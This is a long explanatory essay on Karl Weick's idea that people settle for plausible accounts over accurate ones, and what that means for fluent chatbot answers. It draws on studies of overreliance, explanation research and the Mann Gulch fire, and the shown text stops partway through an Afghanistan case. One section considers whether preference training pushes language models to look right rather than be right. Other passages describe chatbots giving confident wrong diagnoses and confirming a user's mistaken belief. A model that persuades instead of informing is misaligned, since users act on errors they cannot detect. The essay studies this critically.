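# Plausibility over accuracy in human sensemaking and the risk from fluent AI outputs

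## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Plausibility over accuracy is one of seven properties that Karl Weick (1936–2026), an organizational theorist at the University of Michigan, attributed to sensemaking. Sensemaking is the process by which people work out what is going on in a confusing situation so that they can act. Weick held that people look for an explanation good enough to act on and seldom go on to find the accurate one. Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to machine learning in *Sensible AI*. The idea has become more pressing because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce plausible explanations of almost anything in seconds, some of them wrong.

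In an invented example, Marta's six-year-old car has started badly all week. On cold mornings the engine turns over slowly and the dashboard lights dim, and on Thursday she hears only a click. She describes this to a chatbot and reads in its four tidy paragraphs that cold weather cuts the current a battery can deliver, that slow cranking and dim lights are classic signs of a failing battery, and that a replacement should solve the problem. She buys a battery, but the car fails again at the next frost because the real fault is a corroded ground cable, which carries current between the engine and the battery.

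Marta's account, meaning the explanation she has settled on, is that an old battery has given out in the cold. Plausibility is how far an account fits what a person already knows and seems able to have happened. Marta's account is highly plausible because she knows that batteries die in winter. Accuracy is how far an account matches the facts, whether or not anyone can check. Hers matches them poorly, since the old battery was fine. The four paragraphs were also fluent, meaning easy to read and understand, and would have been just as fluent whatever the state of the cable. In machine output, fluency also includes polish and a confident tone.

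She has also acquired a frame, the structure (a story, map, diagnosis or category) that determines which facts a person notices and how she interprets them. In *FOCUS*, a study of sensemaking for the US Army, Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007) say that a frame defines the elements of a situation, relates them to one another and filters out whatever seems irrelevant.

Suppose the chatbot had got one fact wrong, such as saying that the car takes a 60 amp-hour battery when it takes a 70. The clerk in the parts shop would look up the model and correct the number, and nothing else in Marta's understanding would change. A wrong frame is harder to correct, because she interprets evidence against it to fit it. Before she buys the new battery, a neighbor jump-starts the car, and Marta takes this as proof that the battery was flat. In fact, the neighbor clamped the negative lead to the engine block,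 which bypassed the corroded cable. A meter then shows 12.6 volts, the reading of a fully charged battery, but she tells herself that an old battery can hold its voltage and still fail under load, which does happen. When the new battery fails too, she suspects that her trips are too short to recharge it.

Sieck and colleagues call this preserving the frame. They drew partly on 14 accounts by people who had got lost while driving. A lost driver may misidentify one landmark after another to keep believing that the map is right. Weick (2020), in *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing*, wrote that sensemaking "is about frames and not decisions". Marta's case fits the remark, because her decision to buy a battery was sensible given what she thought was going on.

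### How developers train a language model

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers run it over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web, and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Barolo (2026) explains this process for non-specialists in *From Tokens To Agents*. Without further training, a model tends to reproduce the patterns of its sources, including harmful and biased ones, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, is trained to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. It learns only from the choices, even when raters check the facts before choosing. Under the usual formula, two answers with equal scores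 are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer that scores two points higher than the other has about an 88% chance. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. They use a reward model to save money, since people don't have to rate every new answer, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains.

Human approval is one of several influences on a finished model. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes increasingly elaborate pipelines that combine text prediction, worked examples, preference training and other reinforcement learning. Some methods train directly on the raters' choices, without a reward model.

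### The four links of the argument

The argument that fluent AI output poses a special risk depends on four claims: people stop looking for an explanation once they have a plausible one, fluent text makes an explanation more plausible, training makes models more convincing than correct, and nothing later corrects the error. Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

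Weick argued that people stop at a plausible account, mainly because there is more information than they can take in before they have to act. Kaur and colleagues apply this to AI, writing that people who have plausible explanations for a machine's prediction "are not inclined to search for the accurate one". They offer this as a claim for researchers to test, and their examples, such as a radiologist who reads too much into an AI's heat map of a chest X-ray, are hypothetical. Sally Maitlis, who studies organizations at Oxford, told Butcher for an Academy of Management article that the first plausible story can be comforting and may close off further sensemaking. This part of the argument fails if people keep checking when the stakes are high or a detail looks odd. It can be checked against accident investigations, which record what people did with contrary evidence, and laboratory tasks that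 count how many participants look past the obvious reading.

In one such task, from Sieck and colleagues, participants read about a real case in Kosovo. US forces had replaced the armored escort of a student bus with a lightly armed guard, and ridership had fallen from 60–80 students a day to 10. The planners had assumed the students were choosing whether to ride, but their mothers were keeping them off the bus. Only 5% of laypeople asked who was making the decision, compared with 23% of military information specialists with field experience and 50% of the experts. The groups were small, and participants working from a written scenario could not go and ask the people involved, but most people outside the expert group did not question the central assumption.

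Marta might have been more suspicious of a misspelled forum post than she was of four clean paragraphs. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that language models state fabrications in the same confident prose as facts, so users mistake polish for reliability. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), which had people evaluate model outputs over three rounds, similarly concluded that mistakes are harder to find the more the language resembles understanding. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) points out that readers cannot tell from the output whether a plausible sentence reflects something about meaning or only which words tend to occur together. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) adds that the training text is full of explanations that people reached by reasoning. When a model names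 the battery as the most likely explanation, the sentence has the form of a conclusion from evidence, and the user feels that somebody has weighed the alternatives.

Testing this link properly requires holding a text's content constant and varying only its ease of reading or its tone. Trials that show people the same AI answers with and without explanations are also relevant, though an explanation adds content as well as polish. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, that is, without stating the reasons that produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies in which people often found a model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even though the answer was wrong. The link would weaken if readers learned to discount polish, which is conceivable now that polished text is so easy to produce.

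The claim about training is that when raters cannot tell a right answer from one that merely looks right, both earn the same reward, so training may push a model toward looking right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this kind of training "both powerful and fragile" because its reward comes from human judgment or from a learned stand-in for it. The relevant experiments compare how often people approve of a model's answers, and how often those answers are correct, before and after this training. The claim gains support if approval rises but correctness does not, and loses some if both rise. The wider argument could hold even if this claim is false, since a model that is always fluent and occasionally wrong would have misled Marta just as well. But if training does reward persuasion, more of the same training will not fix the problem and could make it worse.

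Finally, the error has to last. Marta's car broke down again, which gave her a reason to reconsider. A person who asks about history may never get such a signal. Whether an error lasts depends largely on how much time and effort it takes to check the answer. Marta could have found the bad cable in a few minutes with a cheap meter if she knew where to put the probes. It also matters whether people get ground-truth feedback, meaning that someone tells them the correct answer after they have decided. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied this feedback in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Their participants discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot that, depending on the group, argued for right answers, wrong answers or a mixture. With feedback after each conversation, people followed the consistently right chatbot 67% of the time and the consistently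 wrong one 21%. Without feedback, they followed the wrong one 48% of the time and the right one 38%. Records of everyday use and of errors that came to light can show how often people outside the laboratory check answers or find out that they were wrong.

### Measuring reliance and overreliance

Reliance is how often a person follows the AI's answer. Overreliance is following a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. These terms describe behavior, and Ibrahim and colleagues separate them from trust, which is an attitude. Someone may distrust a chatbot and still follow its answer to save time.

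A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. A person answers 100 two-option questions with help from an AI that is right on 70 of them. In one condition she sees only the AI's answer, and in the other she also sees an explanation. With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers followed (of 70) | 56 | 63 |
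| Wrong AI answers followed (of 30) | 18 | 24 |
| Reliance (of 100) | 74 | 87 |
| Overreliance | 18 of 30, or 60% | 24 of 30, or 80% |
| Underreliance | 14 of 70, or 20% | 7 of 70, or 10% |
| Final score | 56 + 12 = 68 | 63 + 6 = 69 |

The explanations made her more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. She answered seven more questions correctly because she accepted good advice she would otherwise have rejected, but missed six more because she accepted mistakes she would otherwise have caught. A researcher who measured only agreement would see it rise from 74 to 87 and might report that explanations build confidence in the system, while one who measured only her score would see almost no change. Neither would notice that she now accepts four out of five wrong answers. With or without explanations, she scores below the 70 she would have reached by accepting every answer.

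Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make this case against using agreement as a measure. They reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. They kept 22 studies that measured such reliance objectively, out of 729 search results, and excluded several that had recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind.

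Overreliance has more than one definition. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrower one, which counts only people who had the right answer, saw wrong advice and switched. Suppose that the person in the example, before seeing any advice, had been right on 16 of the 30 questions that the AI got wrong and had made the same mistake as the AI on the other 14. With explanations, she kept her answer on 6 of the 16 and switched on 10. The narrower rate is 10 of 16, or 63%, while the broader rate for the same answers was 80%. The narrower measure isolates the harm done by the advice, but it requires an experimenter to collect a first answer before showing the AI's. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a multi-step procedure of this kind, which differs from Marta's situation because she, like many people who turn to a chatbot, had no diagnosis of her own before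 she asked.

A high rate of overreliance is also not always bad. If the AI were right on 95 of the 100 questions, a person who accepted every answer would have an overreliance rate of 100% but a score of 95, and she might score lower if she chose which answers to accept. Raees and Papangelis would still not call her reliance appropriate, because she is only complying. Whether that matters in practice depends on how much harm the five errors do and whether anyone else can catch them.

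## Weick's theory, and how it has been applied to AI

Weick worked on sensemaking for more than fifty years. He published his first book on it, *The Social Psychology of Organizing*, in 1969, and listed its seven properties in *Sensemaking in Organizations* in 1995. The second chapter of the 1995 book gives each property a short section. Plausibility comes last, in about six pages headed "Driven by Plausibility Rather Than Accuracy". The table below follows Kaur and colleagues' summary of the seven properties and applies each to Marta's car.

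| Property | Meaning | In Marta's case |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | People prefer accounts that let them keep a good opinion of themselves | She likes to think she looks after her car, and an old battery is nobody's fault |
| Retrospective | People understand events by looking back at them | The week's slow starts become warning signs only after Thursday's click |
| Enactive | People help to create the situation they then have to explain | By fitting a new battery, she changes the car she is trying to diagnose |
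| Social | Conclusions depend on a person's upbringing and on who will hear them | She wants an explanation she can repeat to the clerk in the parts shop |
| Ongoing | Sensemaking competes with everything else, and interruptions and moods affect it | She reads the chatbot's answer while late for work |
| Extracted cues | A few noticed details stand in for the whole | Dim lights and slow cranking stand in for the entire electrical system |
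| Plausibility | People need an account good enough to get on with what they are doing | The battery story tells her what to buy |

The other six properties affect what seems plausible. People find an account more plausible if it flatters them, suits the audience they expect or matches their mood.

### Why accuracy comes second

Weick gives eight reasons for putting accuracy second, and Kaur and colleagues pick out three as the most important. First, people have too much information, so they filter what they notice by what seems relevant. Second, this filter is biased, but the bias can help people act by leaving them with a manageable number of facts. Third, people who are still making sense of a situation cannot tell whether their perceptions are accurate until after they have acted. *Plausibility over Accuracy* (2013), a blog digest of the same pages, adds two more reasons. One detail can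 mean several things, just as Marta's dim lights could point to the battery, the cable or the alternator. Most action in organizations is also urgent, so people trade accuracy for speed.

Besides arguing that accuracy takes a lot of time and effort, Weick called deliberation "futile in a changing world where perceptions, by definition, can never be accurate", and he wrote that even if accuracy were important, "executives seldom produce it". His point about change applies well to a manager judging a market that will have moved before the analysts finish their report. It is much weaker for Marta, whose cable stays corroded while she looks for a meter. A date, a drug dose and the wording of a statute also stay the same long enough for someone to check them. Weick's reasons justify a rough account of something that is changing or open to interpretation, but they do little to justify one when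 the fact is fixed and easy to look up.

Weick thought people need a good story rather than accuracy. The story should be coherent, reasonable and memorable, fit past experience and resonate with other people. People should be able to construct it by looking back and then use it to look ahead. It should capture feeling as well as thought, leave room for "embellishment to fit current oddities" and be "fun to construct". None of these criteria requires the story to be true, although a story that is reasonable and fits experience cannot be wildly false. Weick also borrowed the psychologist Fiske's idea that people believe what can account for their sensory experience but is also interesting, appealing and relevant to their goals. Marta's account only had to fit the evidence she had noticed, but that evidence was enough to rule out a flat tire as the cause of the click.

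Ten years later, plausibility moved from the list of properties into the definition. In *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking*, Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (2005) defined sensemaking as "the ongoing retrospective development of plausible images that rationalize what people are doing". They also wrote that it turns circumstances into a situation that people understand in words and that serves as a springboard for action. Weick held that sensemaking both prompts action and rationalizes it afterwards, in a loop. In his 2020 essay, the loop runs from a confused flow of events to hunches, then to words, then to actions, and back to the flow of events, which the actions have changed.

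### How action is supposed to correct the account

Weick thought plausibility was adaptive because of this loop. A person with a plausible account acts on it, and her action produces facts she would not have got by waiting. Maitlis told Butcher that leaders in ambiguous situations often cannot think their way to clarity before they act, and that they "need small probes, experiments, and rapid feedback". Marta's new battery was such a probe, though an expensive one, and its failure was good evidence against her account.

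This works only if the action is safe enough to learn from and its result depends on whether the account is true. Weick knew that either condition can fail, and dealt with the first in *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations* (1988). In a crisis, the action that would help people understand what is happening often makes the crisis worse. For example, an operator who opens a valve to find the source of the pressure may cause a leak.

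The other failure appears in an example that Weick's 2020 essay takes from the medical ethicist Wilkinson. Doctors predict that an infant born at 22 or 23 weeks will almost certainly die. They therefore withdraw life support, and the infant dies. Because the doctors acted on the prediction, the death matches it whether or not it was right, and so could not have corrected them. The death may also go into the statistics as one more at 22 weeks, and so make doctors more confident in the next prediction.

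William Starbuck, another organizational theorist, doubted that action corrects much in organizations. In *Organizations as Action Generators*, Starbuck (1983) argued that organizations mostly act without reflecting or adapting, and then create problems, successes and threats to justify what they did. Because they adjust only in small steps that make sense to top managers, they "change too little and inappropriately". If he was right, an organization that acts more will have more actions to justify and may not learn from them.

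Mezias and Starbuck ask whether managers need accurate perceptions in the title of a 2003 paper, "Managers and their inaccurate perceptions: Good, bad or inconsequential?", which appears in the reference list of *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking*. The answer probably depends on the decision. Suppose a shop manager believes that half her customers live within a mile, when only a third do. She will put flyers through the same doors either way, so her mistake does no harm. If she uses the same figure to choose the site of a second shop, it could ruin her. Starbuck leans toward "bad" in his 1983 paper, since he connects organizations' poor adjustment with the fact that nearly all of them disappear. But managers of surviving organizations may have been just as wrong about their surroundings, and a count of failures alone cannot rule that out.

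### The map of the Pyrenees

Weick's best-known illustration is a war story. A young lieutenant in a Hungarian detachment in the Alps sent a patrol out into the ice. It snowed for two days, and when the patrol did not return, he believed he had sent his own people to their deaths. They came back on the third day. They had thought they were lost and expected to die, but then one of them found a map in his pocket. That calmed them down. They pitched camp, waited out the storm and then used the map to find their bearings. When the lieutenant looked at the map, he saw that it showed the Pyrenees, not the Alps. The usual moral is that when you are lost, any old map will do.

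Thomas Basbøll, a writing consultant at Copenhagen Business School, and Henrik Graham wanted to know whether the story was true, but instead found out where Weick had got it. *Substitutes for strategy research* (Basbøll and Graham, 2006) traces Weick's wording to "Brief Thoughts on Maps", a poem by the Czech immunologist Miroslav Holub that the *Times Literary Supplement* published in English in 1977. Gelman (2012), in *another day another plagiarist*, prints the poem and one of Weick's versions one after the other. Basbøll counted half a dozen differences in 144 words. For instance, Weick changed "wasteland" to "wilderness" and dropped the opening lines, in which Holub says that he heard the story from the Hungarian biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi. Weick also presented the story as a real event that took place "during military maneuvers in Switzerland".

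Weick replied in the same issue of the journal. He said that he had lost the article containing the poem, was no longer sure where he had read the story and had "reconstructed the story as best I could". He wrote that he had taken no credit for it, had used it as one example among many, and had credited Holub in new work once a colleague told him the source. He said he would do the same again, apart from adding a footnote saying "source unknown". Peter Klein quoted this reply in a comment on *Pomo Periscope XX* (Foss, 2010) and could not believe that anyone would reconstruct a poem almost word for word from memory. In *Karl Weick and I* (2006), Basbøll had already said he thought it far more likely that Weick had copied the passage into his notes and forgotten to mark it as a quotation. He also pointed out that the later versions named Holub but still had no quotation marks.

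A plagiarized story can still be true, but Weick's readers believed they were reading about a real incident, and readers of a poem would have been more careful. The medical researcher Oscar Hechter had told the story in 1972, five years before the poem, in the proceedings of a conference on cell membranes. He set it in the First World War and also credited Szent-Györgyi, so Holub's version and Hechter's both lead back to one man's telling. Nick Cox, a geographer with long experience of finding his way in mountains, commented on Gelman's post that the story seemed too far-fetched to be credible, because the soldiers would have had to be carrying a map of the Pyrenees by chance and then not notice that the place names were wrong.

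Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, drew on Basbøll's research in a second post, *"Any old map will do" meets "God is in every leaf of every tree"* (2012), to list the morals that people had attached to the story. For Hechter, the map was like a tentative scientific model, valuable because it encourages people to keep going. In the mid-1980s Weick told the story to Bob Engel, a Wall Street executive, and the moral became that any old map will do. By 1995 Weick was applying it to leaders, who should give their followers some confidence, get them moving and "be sure they look closely at cues created by their actions". In a 1998 talk he said that any old story will do for puzzles in the human condition.

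Gelman's objection is that people learn from a true anecdote through the details that don't fit their thesis. If the teller changes those details and hides the source, the audience can get only "empty confirmation" from it. One such detail is what the map did. In Hechter's version it gave the men hope, so they made camp, waited for the snow to stop and walked back. The contents of the map hardly matter in this version, because calm people who sit out a storm have a better chance whatever map they carry. In Holub's version the soldiers also used the map to find their bearings, and Weick kept that line. This is a much stranger claim, because it means that false information about the terrain helped them to cross it.

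Even a fully documented version would be weak evidence, because a patrol that died following the wrong map could not have reported it.

### Description, claim of success and advice

Weick's reasons for putting accuracy second do not depend on the story about the soldiers. However, writers use the phrase "plausibility over accuracy" to mean at least three different things, and some of these rely on the story more than others.

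As a description, Weick's claim about plausibility means that people usually settle for an account that is good enough to act on. Researchers can test this by observing what people do, and it could be true even if the habit were disastrous.

It can also be a claim that the habit works, meaning that people who act on a plausible account do at least as well as those who hold out for an accurate one. The story supported this claim with a vivid case in which a false account saved lives. Without it, someone would have to compare outcomes, for example between lost patrols with the wrong map and lost patrols with none. In the comments on Gelman's second post, one reader defended the claim from experience of Silicon Valley, where companies that wait for better information fail slowly and a leader may do better to flip a coin and look confident. Basbøll agreed that this is sometimes true, but objected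 that nobody knows in advance when, and that Weick doesn't help people distinguish situations where a false map will do from those where it will "lead you off a cliff".

Taken as advice, Weick's theory means that leaders should act on a plausible account and inspire confidence in it. Basbøll considered this dangerous. He cited a 1982 paper in which, by his account, Weick said that presidents need confidence in their actions rather than warnings about the dangers. He also argued that social science of this kind "underwrote" the financial crisis, since Wall Street was confident in its models and had little interest in checking them. That seems like a lot of blame to put on a theory of organizations, and Gelman answered that bankers should have known to discount reassurance from someone they were probably paying well.

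Weick's advice in his 2020 essay is more guarded because it combines belief with doubt. His example is a safety protocol for wildfire crews. Crews post lookouts and stay in communication, which uses what they know about the fire, but they also plan at least two escape routes and a safety zone in case they are wrong. A patrol that followed this advice would use its map and check it against the first valley it reached.

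Of the three, the argument about AI needs only the description, and it can grant that plausible accounts often serve people well.

### Criticisms of the theory

Sandberg and Tsoukas (2015), in *Making sense of the sensemaking perspective*, reviewed the research that grew out of Weick's work and found surprisingly little criticism of it, given its influence. They identified five limitations. Researchers neglect how people make sense of the future. They study disruptions and ignore routine activity. Their concept of enactment, that people help to produce the situation they face, is ambiguous. They confuse first-order with second-order sensemaking, roughly understanding a situation from inside it with interpreting it from outside. And they concentrate on thought and language and overlook the body.

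The point about routine matters most for AI. Weick was mainly interested in surprises and breakdowns, when people know something is wrong and look for an explanation. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarize a contract is not confused and has no sense of alarm to keep her looking. A theory built on emergencies may not describe her well. She might check less than Weick would expect because nothing has gone wrong, or more because she is in no hurry.

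The ambiguity of enactment also makes it unclear what accuracy means. If a manager's belief that her team is demoralized leads her to treat them in a way that demoralizes them, it is hard to say what an accurate belief would have been at the start. The distinction between plausible and accurate is clearest where people's beliefs do not affect the facts, as with Marta's cable, which was corroded before she formed any opinion about it.

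Weick conceded part of this criticism. In the 2020 essay he adopted Sandberg and Tsoukas's distinction between immanent sensemaking, which happens while people are absorbed in a task, and deliberate sensemaking, which starts when something interrupts them. He warned against treating the deliberate kind as the main one just because it is easier to see.

Sandberg and Tsoukas also doubted that sensemaking is a theory in the strict sense. Weick had already called it "a set of heuristics rather than ... an algorithm" in 1995, meaning rules of thumb for noticing things. Heuristics can be very productive, and in 2020 Tsoukas, Patriotta and colleagues credited Weick's 1969 book as the basis for several research programs. But a rule of thumb makes no prediction that could fail. "Plausibility over accuracy" doesn't specify how many people will stop at a plausible account, how soon they will stop, or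 what would make them look further.

Weick's theory does not explain how people judge plausibility either. Gary Klein, who also worked on the US Army study of frames, took up this question with several colleagues. In Klein (2023), they note that Weick listed plausibility among his properties of sensemaking, and they try to work out what a plausibility judgment consists of. This was still a research question 28 years after Weick's book, which suggests that the theory had left much to its readers' intuition.

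### What Kaur and colleagues take from Weick

Researchers on explainable AI mostly try to design better explanations of a model's predictions. Kaur and colleagues argue that better explanations will never be enough, because what people take from an explanation also depends on who they are, whom they work with and what else is happening. They turned each of Weick's seven properties into a claim about AI. To illustrate identity, they imagine a woman who opposes COVID-19 vaccines and whose post a social media platform has removed. The platform gives her four reasons: the type of content, her previously flagged posts, her predicted political affiliation and the topic. She settles on the political reason, which lets her keep her opinion of herself, and doesn't look for any other explanation.

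Kaur and colleagues use the radiologist and her heat map to illustrate their claim that people do not search among plausible explanations for the accurate one. She has to decide whether a chest X-ray shows COVID-19, and the heat map marks the parts of the image that most influenced the software's prediction. Some areas inside the lungs are highlighted, as anyone would expect with a lung disease, so she accepts the prediction. Kaur and colleagues then imagine a more careful radiologist, who notices that the edges of the image near the shoulders and diaphragm are also highlighted. She might tell herself that the patient was coughing and could not keep still. In fact, the model is relying partly on laterality markers, the labels that show which side of the body is which. In the training images, these happened to differ between patients with and without the disease.

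DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported in 2021 that real AI systems for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays relied on shortcuts of this sort. The radiologist is hypothetical, and nobody counted how many radiologists would explain away the highlighted edges. A real radiologist might be harder to fool, since she can read the X-ray herself and knows what the markers are for.

They also go further than Weick's reasons support when they write that as long as an explanation is plausible, "there is no reason for an individual to evaluate it for accuracy". Weick's managers had too much information, too little time and a situation that kept changing. The radiologist has reasons to check, because she is looking at one image that stays the same and has her patient and her license to think about. Researchers have to test whether those reasons are strong enough on a busy shift.

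The example also raises two separate questions, whether the patient has COVID-19 and why the model produced that diagnosis. The model could be right for a bad reason, and then the radiologist would treat the patient correctly while misunderstanding the software. Her misunderstanding would do harm later, at a hospital that labels its X-rays differently. A study that scores only her diagnoses would not detect this misunderstanding.

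Kaur and colleagues also expect people to understand a model less well if they see its explanation before they have thought about the case themselves. The radiologist who sees the highlighted lungs at once doesn't need to ask what would count as a good reason for the prediction, and she can more easily build a plausible story that agrees with the model.

### A different lesson from the same book

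Kaur and colleagues treat the pull of plausible explanations as a weakness that designers should allow for. Pan Li of Georgia Tech's business school draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Weick. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) takes from Weick the ideas that an account is valuable partly because it can guide effective action, and that there is usually more than one account worth having. Li proposes that AI systems should generate a set of explanations and select them partly by how useful they are.

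A simulation shows why Li distrusts single explanations. Li generated 10,000 credit scores from a formula with four inputs, so Li knew the true importance of each. Li then trained five types of model on the scores, all with low error, and applied SHAP, a standard method for dividing a prediction among its inputs. In the formula, a person's credit history moves the score by 31.25 points on average, but the five estimates ranged from 27.7 to 35.4. Missed payments matter slightly less than the share of available credit a person uses (24 points against 25), but two of the five models ranked them in the opposite order. Someone who saw only one of these explanations would have a plausible account from an accurate model and would not know that the other explanations differed.

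Li also proves that an explanation can do well overall and still fail badly when the mix of cases changes. Suppose an explanation's average error is within ε of the true model's, but is worse by an average of δ on some subset of cases. If a fraction λ of new cases is drawn specifically from that subset, the explanation's average error exceeds the true model's by at least λδ − ε. With δ = 10, ε = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the excess is at least 1.5, three times the largest gap possible under the original mix. Marta's battery story has the same weakness. It is right about most cars that start slowly in the cold, but it fails more often at a garage in a town that salts its roads in winter, where more cars have corroded cables.

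To show that imperfect explanations can still help, Li asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to predict the credit scores with and without an explanation of the formula. Without one, its predictions were off by 4.49 points on average. The average error fell to 1.78 points with an explanation that had 10% noise, and to 0.63 with the exact explanation.

A wrong explanation did better than none, but this is weak support for the soldiers' story, because an explanation with 10% noise is more like a smudged map of the Alps than a map of the Pyrenees. Predictions also kept improving as the noise fell. Li's definition lets an explanation into the set only if it is both useful and close to the true one. Li calls this closeness faithfulness, but it measures whether the explanation matches the real pattern in the data, which is a kind of accuracy, and not whether it gives the model's own reasons.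 Li's proof that such a set exists also assumes that a badly wrong explanation cannot lead to nearly perfect predictions by accident. This assumption rules out Weick's favorite case, in which soldiers find their way home with a map of the wrong mountains.

Li also uses "useful" in a narrow sense, to mean that an explanation helps a model to predict, and leaves whether people find it useful to future work. The disagreement with Kaur and colleagues is therefore smaller than it looks. A set of explanations could improve a system's predictions while the people reading them still chose the most appealing one, as Kaur and colleagues expect people to do when given several. Li's system removes that choice by merging the set into one final explanation. Merging should remove the quirks of individual models, but it again leaves the reader with a single plausible text, and whether she can see how much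 the original explanations disagreed depends on how the designers present it.

### Accounts that arrive ready-made

Weick mostly described people who put together their own accounts, while Marta received hers in four finished paragraphs. A wrong account can meet resistance at several points in Weick's loop, but one that arrives ready-made might not meet the same resistance at each of them.

If Marta had tried to diagnose the car herself, she would probably have opened the hood, and she might have seen the green crust on the cable. The chatbot had only what she typed, so its answer left out whatever she had failed to notice, and she could not tell which parts of it were guesses. But she might well have guessed the battery on her own, as her neighbor would have. People can also become attached to an account because they built it. Weick thought that people make sense of things in ways that protect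 their identity, and the 1995 book has a section on the role of commitment. By that logic, Marta could find a machine's diagnosis easier to give up because the mistake would not be her own. The theory can therefore support the prediction that using a chatbot makes a wrong diagnosis harder to correct or the prediction that it makes one easier to correct, and it gives no way to choose between them.

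Other people provide a second kind of resistance. A manager who explains falling sales to a meeting faces colleagues who know things she doesn't. A conversation with a chatbot is usually private, and in Marta's case all the information about the car comes from her. If several people in an office ask the same chatbot about the same problem, they may come to a meeting with the same account and take their agreement as confirmation.

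Ready-made accounts predate AI. Patients get them from doctors, employees get them from bosses, and the soldiers got theirs from a mapmaker. Organizational researchers call supplying an account to others "sensegiving." In an article on power in sensemaking, Schildt notes that theories of sensemaking have largely left power out. This is a serious gap when the person supplying the account also has power over the recipient, as a boss who decides promotions does. An employee can guess what her boss would like her to believe and allow for it, but it is harder for her to guess what a chatbot's training has inclined it to tell her.

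A wrong diagnosis will leave the car unable to start at the next frost, whether it came from Marta, a mechanic or a chatbot. But a chatbot may make it easier for her to patch the wrong account afterward. A good story, in Weick's sense, leaves room for embellishment to fit oddities, and inventing the embellishment used to take some effort. Now Marta can tell the chatbot that the new battery has failed, mention that she only drives to work and back, and read a fluent paragraph about short trips that never recharge a battery. The same chatbot would have listed a bad ground cable if she had asked what else causes these symptoms. Which answer she gets depends largely on whether she already doubts that the battery is the cause.

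The feedback experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues cannot show whether people drop their own mistakes faster than a chatbot's, because everyone in it talked to a chatbot. An experimenter could test this by letting half the participants work out a diagnosis themselves, giving the other half the same wrong diagnosis in a chatbot's words, and then showing both groups the meter reading of 12.6 volts.

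## Case studies of people who acted on a wrong account

Weick drew much of his theory from accidents, because investigators can often work out what people saw and did while still believing a wrong account. One of his most influential cases is a forest fire that killed 13 men at Mann Gulch, Montana, on August 5, 1949.

### Mann Gulch

*The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993) analyzes the Mann Gulch fire using Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*. Fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote forest, landed at 4:10 p.m. and met a ranger, Jim Harrison, who had been fighting the fire alone. The smokejumpers and the spotters on their plane expected a "10:00 fire", the crew's name for one they could surround by ten o'clock the next morning. This was a sensible expectation for a fire that covered less than 100 acres.

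The foreman, Wagner Dodge, scouted ahead with Harrison and came back worried that the thick forest might be a death trap. He sent the crew across the gulch and down toward the river, ate a quick meal and caught up with them at 5:40. Then he saw that the fire had crossed the gulch 200 yards ahead. He turned the men up a steep slope. Flames 30 feet high were soon chasing them at 610 feet a minute, about 7 miles an hour. Dodge yelled at the men to drop their tools, lit a fire in the grass in front of them and ordered them to lie down in the burned area, but nobody obeyed. He survived in the ashes, two others escaped through a gap in the ridge, and everyone else died.

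Weick lists nine things that made less and less sense to the crew, though some of them were reassuring. The flames across the gulch looked intense, which should have made the crew doubt that this was a 10:00 fire, but one smokejumper was taking photographs, and Dodge and Harrison had stopped to eat. The others concluded that the fire could not be serious. They took Dodge, the foreman, to be calm, although he had just called the place a death trap. They also had little chance to compare impressions, because they hardly knew one another, had spread out in a line, and could not see or hear much through the smoke and noise. Only Dodge saw the fire cross the gulch, so the rest did not know why he had turned them away from the river.

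By the end, the crew's old account had failed and they had nothing to replace it. Weick argues that the order to drop their tools made this worse, because it implied that they were no longer a fire crew. Dodge's own account was accurate, since burned grass cannot burn again, but he seemed to have gone mad to men who had never heard of an escape fire. They rejected a true account because they found it implausible, which supports Weick's description of sensemaking as well as their belief in the 10:00 fire does. It also suggests that training can help, since what people find plausible depends on what they have learned, and smokejumpers now know the tactic.

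There is less evidence about what the men believed than about the fire. Maclean began collecting documents 27 years after the fire, when Dodge was long dead, and had two living witnesses. He took them back to the gulch in 1978 and found that they remembered the minutes before they reached safety less accurately than what came after. In 1951, a member of the Forest Service's inquiry team had also persuaded both of them to change their testimony about the timing. Physical traces and mathematical models of fire helped Maclean reconstruct the race up the hill, but he could not learn from them what the 13 men who died had thought. *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), a blog post on Weick's studies of firefighters, raises the worry that both theory and practical advice rest on these analyses, which may not be right.

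### How people keep or drop a frame

Weick describes a crew that kept its frame too long. The data/frame model of Sieck and colleagues sets out the steps by which people keep a frame or give it up, which Weick does not, and one of the real incidents they collected illustrates the model. In June 2002, an American major responsible for information operations in part of Afghanistan received reports that a provincial governor was meeting with enemies of the United States.

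Sensemaking starts from at most three or four details, which act as anchors and bring a frame to mind. Here the anchor was the meetings, and the frame came easily to mind because most of the major's colleagues already believed that all Afghan officials were corrupt. In that frame, the governor's absence from town for two or three weeks in July looked sinister. People usually then elaborate the frame by looking for more facts that fit it and inferring the ones they lack.

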